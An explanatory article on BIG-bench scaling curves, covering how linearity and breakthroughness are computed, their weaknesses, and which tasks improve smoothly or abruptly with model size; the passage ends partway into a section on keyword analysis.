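# How many BIG-bench tasks improve smoothly with model scale and how many improve abruptly

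## What is BIG-bench, and what does a scaling curve on it show?

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Several hundred researchers released it in June 2022, along with scores for Google and OpenAI models of many sizes. Those scores show how performance on each task changes as models grow. On some tasks the score climbs a little with each increase in size, while on others it stays near the level of guessing over a long range of sizes and then rises steeply. How many tasks follow each pattern matters for forecasting, because a developer can extrapolate a steady climb from small, cheap models, but a late, steep rise does not show up in those models' scores.

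### Origin and make-up

The plan for BIG-bench dates from the 2021 *Workshop on Enormous Language Models* at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers invited outside researchers to contribute tasks, partly so that people without the money to train giant models could take part. Teams at Google and OpenAI committed to running the tasks on models with tens of thousands to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. From the beginning, a stated focus was how scores on different types of task change with model size.

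According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article on the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the organisers chose tasks by ten criteria, including that a task make sense to humans, be too hard for current models and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The tasks include finding the one winning move in a chess position, guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial. Human raters also did the tasks and were allowed to search the web. No model beat the best human on any task, though some beat the average one. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, for example, the best model scored around 76 percent and the average rater about 61 percent.

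Counts of BIG-bench tasks differ. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) gives 204 at the time of release, as does *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted 210 tasks by the shape of their curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and they do not explain the difference. Demonstration tasks may account for part of it. The list of 210 includes five variants of "simple arithmetic", a task that MERA, a Russian benchmark that adopted it, files under the keyword "example task". But leaving out all five would still give 205, so they cannot account for the full difference.

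Subtasks create a much larger discrepancy. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) counted 134 tasks containing 313 subtasks, after dropping tasks that run as programs instead of fixed lists of questions, subtasks with fewer than 100 examples, and subtasks on which every model scored zero. A percentage of "BIG-bench tasks" means little without knowing which of these totals it refers to.

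### The models behind the curves

A scaling curve plots the scores of a model family on one task against scale. A family is a set of models built the same way at different sizes. Scale can mean the number of parameters or the training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. Wei and colleagues classified curves from three model families.

| Family | Developer | Number of sizes | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
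|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ to 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 5.5 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 3.7 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The spacing of these sizes limits what a curve can show. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a rise anywhere in that thirteenfold gap looks like a single step, even if it would look gradual with more models in between. A PaLM curve has only three points, and even the smallest model is fairly large. The amount of training text also sometimes changes with model size. Every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model trained on 132 billion tokens and the 137-billion-parameter one on 674 billion. The right-hand end of a LaMDA curve therefore reflects both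 a bigger model and about five times as much text.

In the BIG-bench results, the names LaMDA and BIG-G very probably refer to the same series of Google models. Ye and colleagues don't list LaMDA in their BIG-bench records, but they do list BIG-G, a family with 2 million to 137 billion parameters. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes BIG-G as "based on LaMDA". *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model, reports the same top size, the same 2.8-trillion-token dataset and the same unusual choices of internal components. Ye and colleagues split the series into BIG-G at temperature 0 (the model always outputs its most likely next token), BIG-G at temperature 1 (it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities), and a sparse version that uses only some of its parameters on any one input.

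### From a question to a score

BIG-bench tests models with few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model continues the text. The model is not trained on the tasks, so its parameters do not change. Wei and colleagues plot BIG-bench results with two solved examples in the prompt, while the records Ye and colleagues collected use from zero to five.

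A score has to be compared with the random baseline, which is the score a model would get by guessing. The baseline is 25 percent when a question has four options and 50 percent when it has two, so a model that scores 50 percent may have learned a good deal if there are four options, or nothing if there are two. When a model has to write out its answer, the baseline is close to zero.

An invented task that asks where the sun rises helps compare the main ways of scoring. The target text is "the sun rises in the east", and three wrong options end in "west", "north" and "south". A small model gives the east, west, north and south options probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.15. A medium model gives them 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15, and a large model gives them 0.45, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10. If the task requires free-form writing, each model outputs its most likely option.

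| Score | Small | Medium | Large | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 0 | 0 | 1 | higher |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 0 | 1 | higher |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 | higher |
| Brier score | 0.935 | 0.695 | 0.445 | lower |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.61 | 1.20 | 0.80 | lower |

Exact string match gives 1 if the output equals the target text and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in different words, such as "in the east" here, would score 0. Multiple-choice grade is based on the probabilities the model assigns to the options, not on the text it writes. It gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

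BLEU comes from machine translation and gives partial credit for overlapping words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the output's runs that also occur in the target. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short. "The sun rises in the west" matches the target on five of its six words, four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four, for a score of 0.76. This is a high score for a wrong answer, so partial credit may not always measure partial ability.

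The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). Equal probabilities on four options give 0.75. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the score also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. If the correct answer is "east" and the model gives it 0.25 and "west" 0.75, the Brier score is 1.125. Spreading that 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options lowers the score to 0.75, even though the probability of "east" hasn't changed. The paper therefore counts improvement on such a question as real only when the score falls below 0.75. Some researchers divide the total by the number of options, which turns the baseline of 0.75 into 0.1875, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

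Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text, averaged over questions. The table uses the probability of the correct option as the probability of that text. Developers also track this loss during training, and it usually falls smoothly as models grow.

In the table, the first two scores are the same for the small and medium models, while the last two improve at every size. Using a single question exaggerates this contrast. A task has many questions, and if models start answering them correctly at different sizes, the average of the 0-or-1 scores can still rise gradually.

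Each BIG-bench task has one preferred metric as its main score, and most of these metrics are of a few kinds. Ye and colleagues retained 93 percent of their records when they kept only those scored by exact string match, multiple-choice grade or a version of ROUGE (a word-overlap measure).

### Three shapes, and two words for a jump

Averaged over many tasks, scores rise gradually with model size. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that BIG-G's accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, with three examples in the prompt, rose from nearly 33 percent at a few million parameters to around 42 percent at over a hundred billion. The curves for individual tasks differ considerably from one another.

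Some curves rise steadily. On qa_wikidata, which asks for facts from an online database, each larger model tends to score somewhat higher than the last. Other curves stay near the baseline and then turn sharply upward. Wei and colleagues show this for a task with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, where GPT-3 models score close to zero below 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models do so below 68 billion. A third group never leaves the baseline. No model that Wei and colleagues considered did better than chance at sudoku or at finding a checkmate in one move. A flat curve could still turn upward at a larger scale, and its shape doesn't show whether it will. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* summarises the BIG-bench result as smooth improvement on most tasks and jumps on others, but there is a good deal of disagreement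 about how to count them.

Part of that disagreement is over terms. In the BIG-bench paper, "breakthrough" refers to a statistic, one of two that the paper defines and that can be computed from a scaling curve. Linearity, in the wording that Ye and colleagues quote, measures "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale". Breakthroughness measures the degree to which a model learns a task only after passing some critical size. Both compare the overall change in score with a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Both are matters of degree, so someone still has to choose how high a breakthroughness value makes a task a breakthrough task.

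Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. For a BIG-bench task, they required near-random scores up to a certain scale and scores well above random after it. Two of them judged the curves together by eye and used the label only where both were confident, because they argued that any numerical rule for "near-random" would also involve a subjective choice. Later writers often conflate emergence with the BIG-bench measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents linearity and breakthroughness as indicators of emergent behaviour. The methods do agree in clear cases such as modified arithmetic, a task that has high breakthroughness and is also on the list of emergent tasks. But breakthroughness is a number computed for one model family, while the emergent label is a yes-or-no judgement on several families together.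 The two can therefore disagree, and counting tasks with high breakthroughness is not the same as counting emergent tasks.

### How old the curves are

GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, PaLM in April 2022 and the BIG-G results in June 2022. The curves describe those models, and language models have since changed a great deal, as results on BIG-bench Hard show. This subset consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. Each task also had to have more than 100 examples and be scored by exact match or multiple choice, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). One of the 23, on formal fallacies, is on Wei and colleagues' list of tasks where every model was at chance. By 2025, leading models scored over 90 percent on the subset overall and nearly perfectly on many of its tasks, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues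 (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

The subset became too easy both because models improved and because its tasks had flaws. Kazemi and colleagues note that eight of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing scores high, and that some questions have shortcuts. For example, in the task on geometric shapes, a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle. They replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one testing a similar skill, and kept revising until two reference models both scored below 70 percent. On the resulting benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model at first averaged 23.9 percent and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 54.2 percent. Their harmonic means, which drop sharply if the score on any single task is very low, were 9.8 and 44.8 percent.

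That margin has shrunk quickly as well. The 2026 model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports 74.4 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, compared with 19.3 percent for the earlier Gemma 3 27B, which was run without the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 used. Google DeepMind does not specify which average it used, so its figures are only roughly comparable with those of Kazemi and colleagues. Still, Gemma 4 31B has less than a fifth as many parameters as the largest GPT-3. A threshold such as "13 billion parameters" on a 2022 curve applies to the model family it was measured on, which was trained with the data and methods of the time.

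## How do linearity and breakthroughness turn a curve into a number?

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in how they calculate the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes, with linearity using a kind of mean and breakthroughness a kind of median. The two measures agree when the score rises steadily but differ widely when it rises in a single jump.

### The formulas

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate the definitions from the BIG-bench paper. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of one model family on one task, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. Then linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B) are:

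L = I(y) / √( mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² )

B = I(y) / √( median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)² )

where

I(y) = sign(arg max y − arg min y) × (max y − min y)

The numerator, I(y), is the signed gap between the highest and lowest scores. "Arg max" is the position of the highest score in the list and "arg min" the position of the lowest. The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative if it is smaller. A task on which models get steadily worse with scale therefore has negative L and B. So does a task on which models steadily improve if the metric is one where lower is better, such as the Brier score, unless the scores are reversed first.

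I(y) is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest comes after the highest. On curves that rise and fall again, this can differ greatly from the last score minus the first. The scores 10, 20, 40, 60, 30, 11 give an I(y) of +50, although the last score is only 1 point above the first. If the first and last models swap scores, I(y) becomes −50 because the lowest score now comes last, even though the curve looks almost the same.

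The denominators use the steps in score between neighbouring model sizes. Each step is squared, which removes its sign, so a fall of 3 points counts as much as a rise of 3. The formula takes the mean or median of these squares, and the square root converts the result back into points. With an odd number of steps, the root median square equals the median step size, ignoring signs. With an even number, the usual convention is to average the two middle squares before taking the root.

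Two other papers give versions of these formulas. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, applied both measures to OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Their formula for I(y) has "arg max" twice where the second should be "arg min". This is clearly a misprint, because it would subtract a number from itself and make L and B zero for every task. They also write the steps as zᵢ without defining the symbol. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use only breakthroughness, which they call the "emergence score" and define with the same formula as B above.

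### Two curves worked through

Suppose six models of increasing size have scores on a task that rise from 10 to 60 percent. In the first case, each model scores 10 points higher than the previous one. In the second, the first five models score around 11 percent and the sixth scores 60.

| | Steady climb | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 11, 12, 11, 12, 60 |
| Steps | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, −1, 1, 48 |
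| Squared steps | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2,304 |
| I(y) | 50 | 50 |
| Root mean square | 10 | 21.5 |
| Root median square | 10 | 1 |
| Linearity (L) | 5 | 2.3 |
| Breakthroughness (B) | 5 | 50 |

The overall change is 50 points in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the denominators. In the late jump, the squared step of 2,304 makes up nearly all of the total and raises the mean to 461.6. The median is the middle value of the sorted squares. Four of the five squares are 1, so the median is 1 however large the fifth is.

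If the last score is raised from 60 to 100, the final step becomes 88 points and I(y) becomes 90. The median step is still 1, so B rises from 50 to 90. The root mean square grows almost in proportion to I(y), to 39.4, so L barely changes, from 2.33 to 2.29. Linearity therefore depends on whether one step dominates the curve, but very little on how big that step is.

### What values are possible

The limits on L and B follow from the formulas by arithmetic; they are derivations, not results reported in these papers.

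L cannot exceed the number of steps. The sizes of the steps between the lowest and highest scores must add up to at least the difference between those scores, so I(y) is at most the sum of all the step sizes. That sum equals the number of steps times the mean step size, and the mean is never larger than the root mean square. Dividing I(y) by the root mean square therefore gives at most the number of steps. L can equal the number of steps only if every step has the same size and direction.

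For a curve that never falls, L also has a minimum, the square root of the number of steps, which it reaches when all the improvement happens in one step. With five steps, L ranges from 2.24 to 5, so the late jump, at 2.3, is close to the minimum.

Curves that go up and down can have even lower linearity. The scores 10, 40, 15, 45, 20, 60 give an L of 1.6 and a B of 1.7. Low linearity is not evidence of a breakthrough, because it can also come from erratic results. Zhao and colleagues describe the BIG-bench paper's curves for low-linearity tasks as oscillating.

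B has no upper limit, because the median step can be as small as one likes while the overall change stays large. On an evenly rising curve, though, B equals the number of steps, just as L does. The same shape therefore gets a different B in each model family:

| Family | Sizes | Steps | L and B for an even climb | Lowest L for a curve that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
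| OPT (as used by Xia and colleagues) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2.65 |
| LaMDA | 13 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 |

A value of B means very little without the number of models. A B of 12 would mean perfectly even progress for LaMDA, but for OPT it would mean that the typical step was less than half the size it would be if progress were even.

Breakthroughness doesn't work for PaLM. The three model sizes give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so B always equals L. Scores of 10, 35 and 60 give 2 for both measures, while scores of 10, 10 and 60 give 1.41 for both, so the curve with the jump has the lower breakthroughness. No PaLM curve can have a B above 2, however abrupt it is.

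Dividing B by L would remove part of this problem. The numerators cancel, leaving the root mean square divided by the root median square. This ratio is 1 for an even climb with any number of steps and about 21 for the late jump. It is also 1 for every PaLM curve, which is fair because two steps can reveal so little.

### Gaps between the sizes

The formulas use model sizes only to order the scores, so neither L nor B corrects for wide gaps in size, such as the one between GPT-3's two largest models.

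*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, for example, gives the accuracy on three-digit addition as 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. The second gain, 72 points, is about ten times the first, but it spans nearly four doublings in model size, while the first spans only about one. The gain per doubling therefore only triples, from roughly 6 points to 19.

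The OPT models that Xia and colleagues tested have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. If a score rises by the same amount with every doubling in size, these six models give an L of 4.6 and a B of 4.4. Both are close to 5, so the uneven spacing has little effect. If the score instead rises by the same amount for every billion parameters added, L is 2.7 and B is 28. Plotted against parameters on an ordinary axis, this score is also a straight line, but B is high because the last step adds 145 billion parameters and the median step adds only 6.3 billion.

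Training models of intermediate sizes can change B greatly. Suppose the last two models of the late-jump curve have 13 and 175 billion parameters, as in GPT-3, and a developer trains three more in between. If these score 24, 36 and 48 percent, B falls from 50 to 5.9, below the 8 for an even climb with eight steps. If they score 11, 12 and 13 percent, B stays at 50 and the evidence for a jump is much stronger. The six original scores are compatible with both outcomes. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024), a study of programming tasks, argues that emergence can only be judged for the sizes tested, because developers could always build others in between.

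Adding models at the bottom of the range can have the opposite effect. If the steady climb from 10 to 60 percent also includes six smaller models whose scores alternate between 10 and 11 percent, the curve has eleven steps, six of 1 point and five of 10 points. The median step drops from 10 points to 1, and B rises from 5 to 50. The late jump has the same B, even though no step here is larger than 10 points. L is 7.4 out of a possible 11, so the curve is also fairly linear.

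This happens because the median is largely unaffected by large changes that occur in fewer than half of the steps. B is high whenever most steps are tiny compared with the overall change, whether the rest of the curve rises suddenly or gradually. The LaMDA family is especially prone to this effect because its thirteen sizes start at 2.1 million parameters. On a difficult task, a large share of its steps may be between models that can't do the task at all.

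### The height and position of a jump

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves L and B unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether a task reports 0.6 or 60 percent, and neither statistic depends on how good the models are. Each curve below covers six models.

| Curve | Scores | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late jump | 10, 11, 12, 11, 12, 60 | 2.3 | 50 |
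| Same jump, higher start | 50, 51, 52, 51, 52, 100 | 2.3 | 50 |
| Tiny late jump | 25.00, 25.02, 25.04, 25.02, 25.04, 26.00 | 2.3 | 50 |
| Early jump | 10, 58, 59, 58, 59, 60 | 2.3 | 50 |

On a task with four options, where guessing gives 25 percent, the second curve starts at twice the random baseline and the third ends one percentage point above it. Neither would therefore meet Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability, but B does not reflect this because it includes no random baseline.

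The early jump raises a different problem. Nearly all the improvement comes between the two smallest models, yet B is the same as for the late jump, because the median does not depend on the order of the steps. The order matters for forecasting, since a developer with only the two smallest models would see the early jump but have no sign of the late one. Someone who wants to find abilities that appear late has to look at the curve itself, or at least record where the largest step falls.

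A task's score can also move in small steps while the models' answers change considerably. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind* (2024) grouped the questions in a task by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose. On easy ones, it rose, fell and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first offset each other, so the overall score stagnated until the trend on the easy questions turned upward. A stretch like this makes the median step small and B large.

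### Zeros and guessing

B is hardest to use on a task where most models score exactly zero. With the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 50, four steps are 0 and one is 50, so the median step is 0 and computing B would require dividing by zero. L is still defined, at 2.24, the lowest value possible for a curve that never falls. B therefore has no value on what is arguably the clearest kind of breakthrough, and whoever computes it has to decide whether to drop the task, call the result infinite or substitute a small number for the zero.

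A few lucky answers can change B from undefined to very large. Suppose the task has 1,000 questions and the second and fourth models each get one right, so the scores are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 50. The median step is now 0.1 points and B is 500, because of two correct answers out of the 5,000 that the five smaller models gave.

Long runs of zeros are most likely when a model has to write out an answer that matches the target exactly. On multiple-choice tasks, guessing usually prevents them. If small models choose at random, their scores fluctuate around the baseline, which keeps the median step above zero. The size of these fluctuations, and therefore B, depends on the number of questions.

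For example, suppose a task has four options per question, the small models guess independently of one another and the largest model answers everything correctly. With 100 questions, the score of a guessing model has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the typical step between two such models is about 4.1 points. The overall change is about 75 points, so B is around 18. Repeating the calculation for larger tests gives the following approximate values:

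| Questions | Typical step between guessing models | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 180 |

The models and their abilities are the same in all three rows. Real models may not guess independently, and if several small ones always pick the first option, their scores will be identical and the median step may be zero. Still, a ranking of tasks by B partly reflects how many questions each task has and how it is scored. A task with written answers will tend to have a higher B than a multiple-choice task even if the underlying improvement is equally sudden.

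### Is there a cut-off?

Schaeffer and colleagues applied B to task-metric-family triplets, each consisting of one task scored by one metric for one model family. In their survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci write that a triplet had to score more than 100 for Schaeffer and colleagues to count it as emergent. They call this "a notably stringent threshold" and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably qualify too.

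Schaeffer and colleagues may not have set this threshold of 100 themselves. They give the formula for the score and then report that at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics show possible emergence, without saying what value of B counts. Their figure plots the scores on an axis from 0 to 600, and the 100 may be someone's reading of that figure. King (2024), in a write-up with the same title as the paper, reports that a machine-learning journal club could not work out how the distribution of scores had led to a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the score "only suggests" emergence, and they use Wei and colleagues' hand-made labels as a second source.

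Berti and colleagues support their objection with an example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10, so B is 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. They regard this as a discontinuous jump that a threshold of 100 would miss. The arithmetic is right, but 8.5 is also well below 20, the bottom of the range they propose.

A low B is also expected with so few models. With three steps, an even climb would have a B of 3, so 8.5 is nearly three times that. L is 2.1, towards the lower end of the 1.7 to 3 range for curves that never fall. Both figures suggest uneven progress. But each of the first two steps doubles the score, so the example is a less clear case of a breakthrough than a curve that stays flat until the last model.

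A threshold of 100 would be strict. Percentage scores can rise by at most 100 points, so the median step would have to be smaller than 1 point. On a test with 100 questions, each scored as right or wrong, the smallest nonzero change is 1 point. For a family with an odd number of steps, such as GPT-3 with seven, B on that test would be either undefined or at most 100, so no curve could pass, however steep. A threshold of 20 would be easier to meet, but the result would still depend on the number of questions and the number of models.

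The kind of rule can matter as well as its strictness. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several rules for deciding when a model has acquired a skill during training, and checks how well pairs of models agree on the order in which skills appear. The average correlation between models is 0.86 when a skill counts as acquired at a fixed score of 0.5, but 0.53 when the threshold is half of the model's own best score. This comparison concerns stages of training rather than model sizes, so it applies only loosely here. But B is also a relative measure, because it judges each curve by that curve's own steps, and there is no reason to expect it to pick out the same tasks as a rule with a fixed score.

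Xia and colleagues computed L and B for the OPT models on multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, but found the two measures "not sufficient" for identifying the patterns. They also checked the curves by hand before labelling 12 tasks as linear and 6 as breakthroughs. They don't describe the curves that made this necessary, but an early jump, a tiny gain or a run of noisy guesses could each have produced a misleading value, and all are easy to spot on a plot. The final labels therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement, as Wei and colleagues' labels do.

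Zhao and colleagues needed no threshold because they used the statistics only to rank curves. They trained small models on a counting task and an addition task with many different random seeds, then picked out the five seeds with the highest B and the five with the highest L for each task. Each task produced both kinds of curve. All the curves in each ranking share the same task, metric and set of model sizes, so most of the distortions described above affect them alike. A ranking of BIG-bench tasks within one model family has only part of this advantage, because the number of steps is constant but the metric, the random baseline and the number of questions vary from task to task.

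## Which tasks scored as breakthroughs, and what do they ask a model to do?

Six BIG-bench tasks are the usual examples of abrupt improvement, but their labels come from different papers. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the BIG-bench paper found high breakthroughness in modified arithmetic, periodic elements and figure-of-speech detection. Ye and colleagues also cite the BIG-bench paper for modified arithmetic. The labels for phonetic transliteration, word unscrambling and repeat-copy logic come from Wei and colleagues, who judged these tasks emergent by eye. They also list modified arithmetic and figure-of-speech detection as emergent, but they put periodic elements among the tasks that improve smoothly.

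| Task | Invented item | Answer | Metric | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified arithmetic | 211 + 304 → 516; 120 + 45 → 166; 433 + 126 → | 560 | Exact string match | Breakthrough and emergent |
| Phonetic transliteration | ðə ʃɪp lɛft æt nun | the ship left at noon | BLEU | Emergent |
| Word unscrambling | plepa | apple | Exact string match | Emergent |
| Periodic elements | Which element has atomic number 26? | iron | Exact string match | Breakthrough |
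| Figure-of-speech detection | He is as stubborn as a mule. | simile | Probably multiple-choice grade | Breakthrough and emergent |
| Repeat-copy logic | Write "red" three times, with "blue" after the second. | red red blue red | Exact string match | Emergent |

### Tasks with digits, sounds and letters

In modified arithmetic, the arrow stands for an operation that the model has to work out from examples. In the table, the rule is to add the two numbers and then add one more. *MERA* (2024) describes a Russian version, built partly from the original questions, in which each question gives five solved lines and the model has to complete a sixth. In the invented example, a model that adds correctly but leaves out the extra one would answer 559 and score zero. A model that finds the rule but gets one digit wrong would also score zero, so a score near zero doesn't show which part of the task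 the model is failing.

The transliteration task uses the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for the sounds of speech. Wei and colleagues describe the task as converting these symbols into ordinary text. *C²LEVA* (2024), a benchmark that follows BIG-bench on this task, includes conversion in both directions and also scores answers with BLEU.

BLEU gives partial credit, but it can give none to a short sentence that is mostly right. If a model writes "the sheep left at noon" for the example in the table, four of its five words are right, but the basic formula gives it a score of zero because neither of its two runs of four words matches the target. Pooling the counts from all sentences before calculating the shares avoids most such zeros.

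Word unscrambling gives the model a jumbled word and asks for the original. In an example from *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), the jumbled word is "nad" and the answer is "and". Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible metric for this task and for repeat-copy logic, because both test whether a model can manipulate its input precisely. However, some jumbles have several solutions. "Rsta" could be "star", "rats" or "arts", and a scorer that accepts only one would mark valid answers wrong.

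*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models on 150 unscrambling items and accepted any valid solution. The models ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and their average accuracy was 57 percent. The models also had to rate their own effort and confidence in the same reply, which may have affected the scores.

### Tasks with facts, labels and instructions

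The periodic elements task has two subtasks, and both ask for the name of a chemical element. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe the first as requiring direct recall and the second as also requiring a small manipulation. For example, the second might ask for the element whose atomic number is 20 plus 6. The twelve models they tested averaged 93 percent on recall and 73 percent on manipulation, so the extra step still causes errors even when models know most of the facts.

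Figure-of-speech detection asks the model to name the device in a sentence, such as simile or hyperbole. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists the task as a breakthrough without giving the metric, which is probably multiple-choice grade because the answer comes from a short list of names. The evidence for a jump is weaker for this task than for the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* excludes it from its experiments because the test set is too small and the results vary too much.

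Repeat-copy logic mixes instructions with the words they apply to. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), a paper on training data that uses the task for evaluation, the model has to tell the two apart and then carry out a series of operations. The task has only 32 examples, so each is worth about 3.1 points. For the eight GPT-3 sizes, breakthroughness on this task is therefore either undefined or at most 32, however sudden the improvement. Even the maximum could look modest compared with values from a larger task.

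### The scale of the jumps

Wei and colleagues place the jump in modified arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and about 10²³ for LaMDA (68 billion). Transliteration and word unscrambling jump at around the same scale. For figure-of-speech detection and repeat-copy logic, they say only that the ability emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA.

In these figures, arithmetic ability doesn't appear at a fixed amount of training compute. GPT-3's performance had jumped by its 13-billion-parameter model, which used 2.31 × 10²² FLOPs, but LaMDA's had not jumped by its 29-billion-parameter model, which used almost the same amount (2.30 × 10²²). The next larger LaMDA model used about five times as much compute, with more than double both the parameters and the training text.

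### Two tasks that climb steadily

The tasks qa_wikidata and linguistic_mappings are at the other extreme. According to Ye and colleagues, the BIG-bench paper marked both as having high linearity. The first asks a model to complete factual statements, such as the invented example "The capital of Mongolia is", with the answer "Ulaanbaatar". The second asks for grammatical changes, such as turning "mouse" into its plural or "she sings" into the past tense.

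A steady climb makes sense for the factual task because it tests thousands of nearly separate facts, some common in the training text and others rare. A larger model can learn some of the rarer facts without learning them all at once, so the average score rises gradually. Linguistic mappings is less obviously a knowledge task, though a model must memorise irregular forms such as "mice" and "sang" word by word.

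The factual curve is also smooth partly because its task has many questions. DataComp-LM lists 20,321 examples for qa_wikidata and 32 for repeat-copy logic. If questions are independent and a model answers half of them correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 0.35 percentage points on the first task and 8.8 on the second. Chance alone can therefore cause large bumps in a repeat-copy curve but only negligible ones in a qa_wikidata curve, so part of the difference in shape may be unrelated to the content of the tasks.

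### Does knowledge grow while procedures jump?

The BIG-bench paper generalises from such examples. According to the summary in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, tasks that depend heavily on knowledge or memorisation improve gradually and predictably, while breakthroughs occur on tasks that have several steps or components, or that use brittle metrics, where a small error can lose the whole score.

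One possible explanation for breakthroughs is that a model gets no credit until it can do every part of a task. Modified arithmetic fits this well, since a model has to infer the rule, do the sum and apply the change. Wei and colleagues suggest another reason for a threshold. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a task with many sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers, and smaller models usually have fewer.

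The periodic elements task fits this explanation less well. It is as pure a memory task as any in BIG-bench, requiring only direct recall of about a hundred names, yet it is one of the three tasks that the survey reports as breakthroughs. The brittle-metric part of the explanation can still cover it, because exact match gives no credit for a near miss. But this makes the theory hard to test, since a gradual rise on a knowledge task fits the theory and a jump can be attributed to the metric.

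The lists that Wei and colleagues compiled contain more exceptions. Their emergent tasks include one on Hindu mythology, which depends mostly on memory, and another on common misconceptions. Their smooth tasks include counting objects and tracking the state of a chess game, both of which take several steps. Five tasks that involve following rules or procedures ended up in five different groups:

| Task | What the model has to do | Shape of the curve |
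|---|---|---|
| Operators | Apply newly defined arithmetic operators | Smooth |
| Modified arithmetic | Infer a changed rule and apply it | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| CS algorithms | Carry out recursion and dynamic programming | Emergent with PaLM |
| Dyck languages | Complete a partly balanced series of brackets | Above chance, but unrelated to scale |
| Multistep arithmetic | Work out a calculation in several stages | Flat |

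The operators and modified arithmetic tasks are especially similar because both require calculating with an unfamiliar rule. The main difference is that the model is given the rule in operators but has to infer it in modified arithmetic. Having to infer the rule may cause the jump, though the two tasks also differ in their questions and in how hard the calculations are.

### The keyword analysis

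Wei and colleagues also looked for patterns across the whole benchmark, using keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual" that submitters had attached to their tasks. For every keyword with at least five tasks, they calculated what share of its tasks were smooth, emergent or flat.

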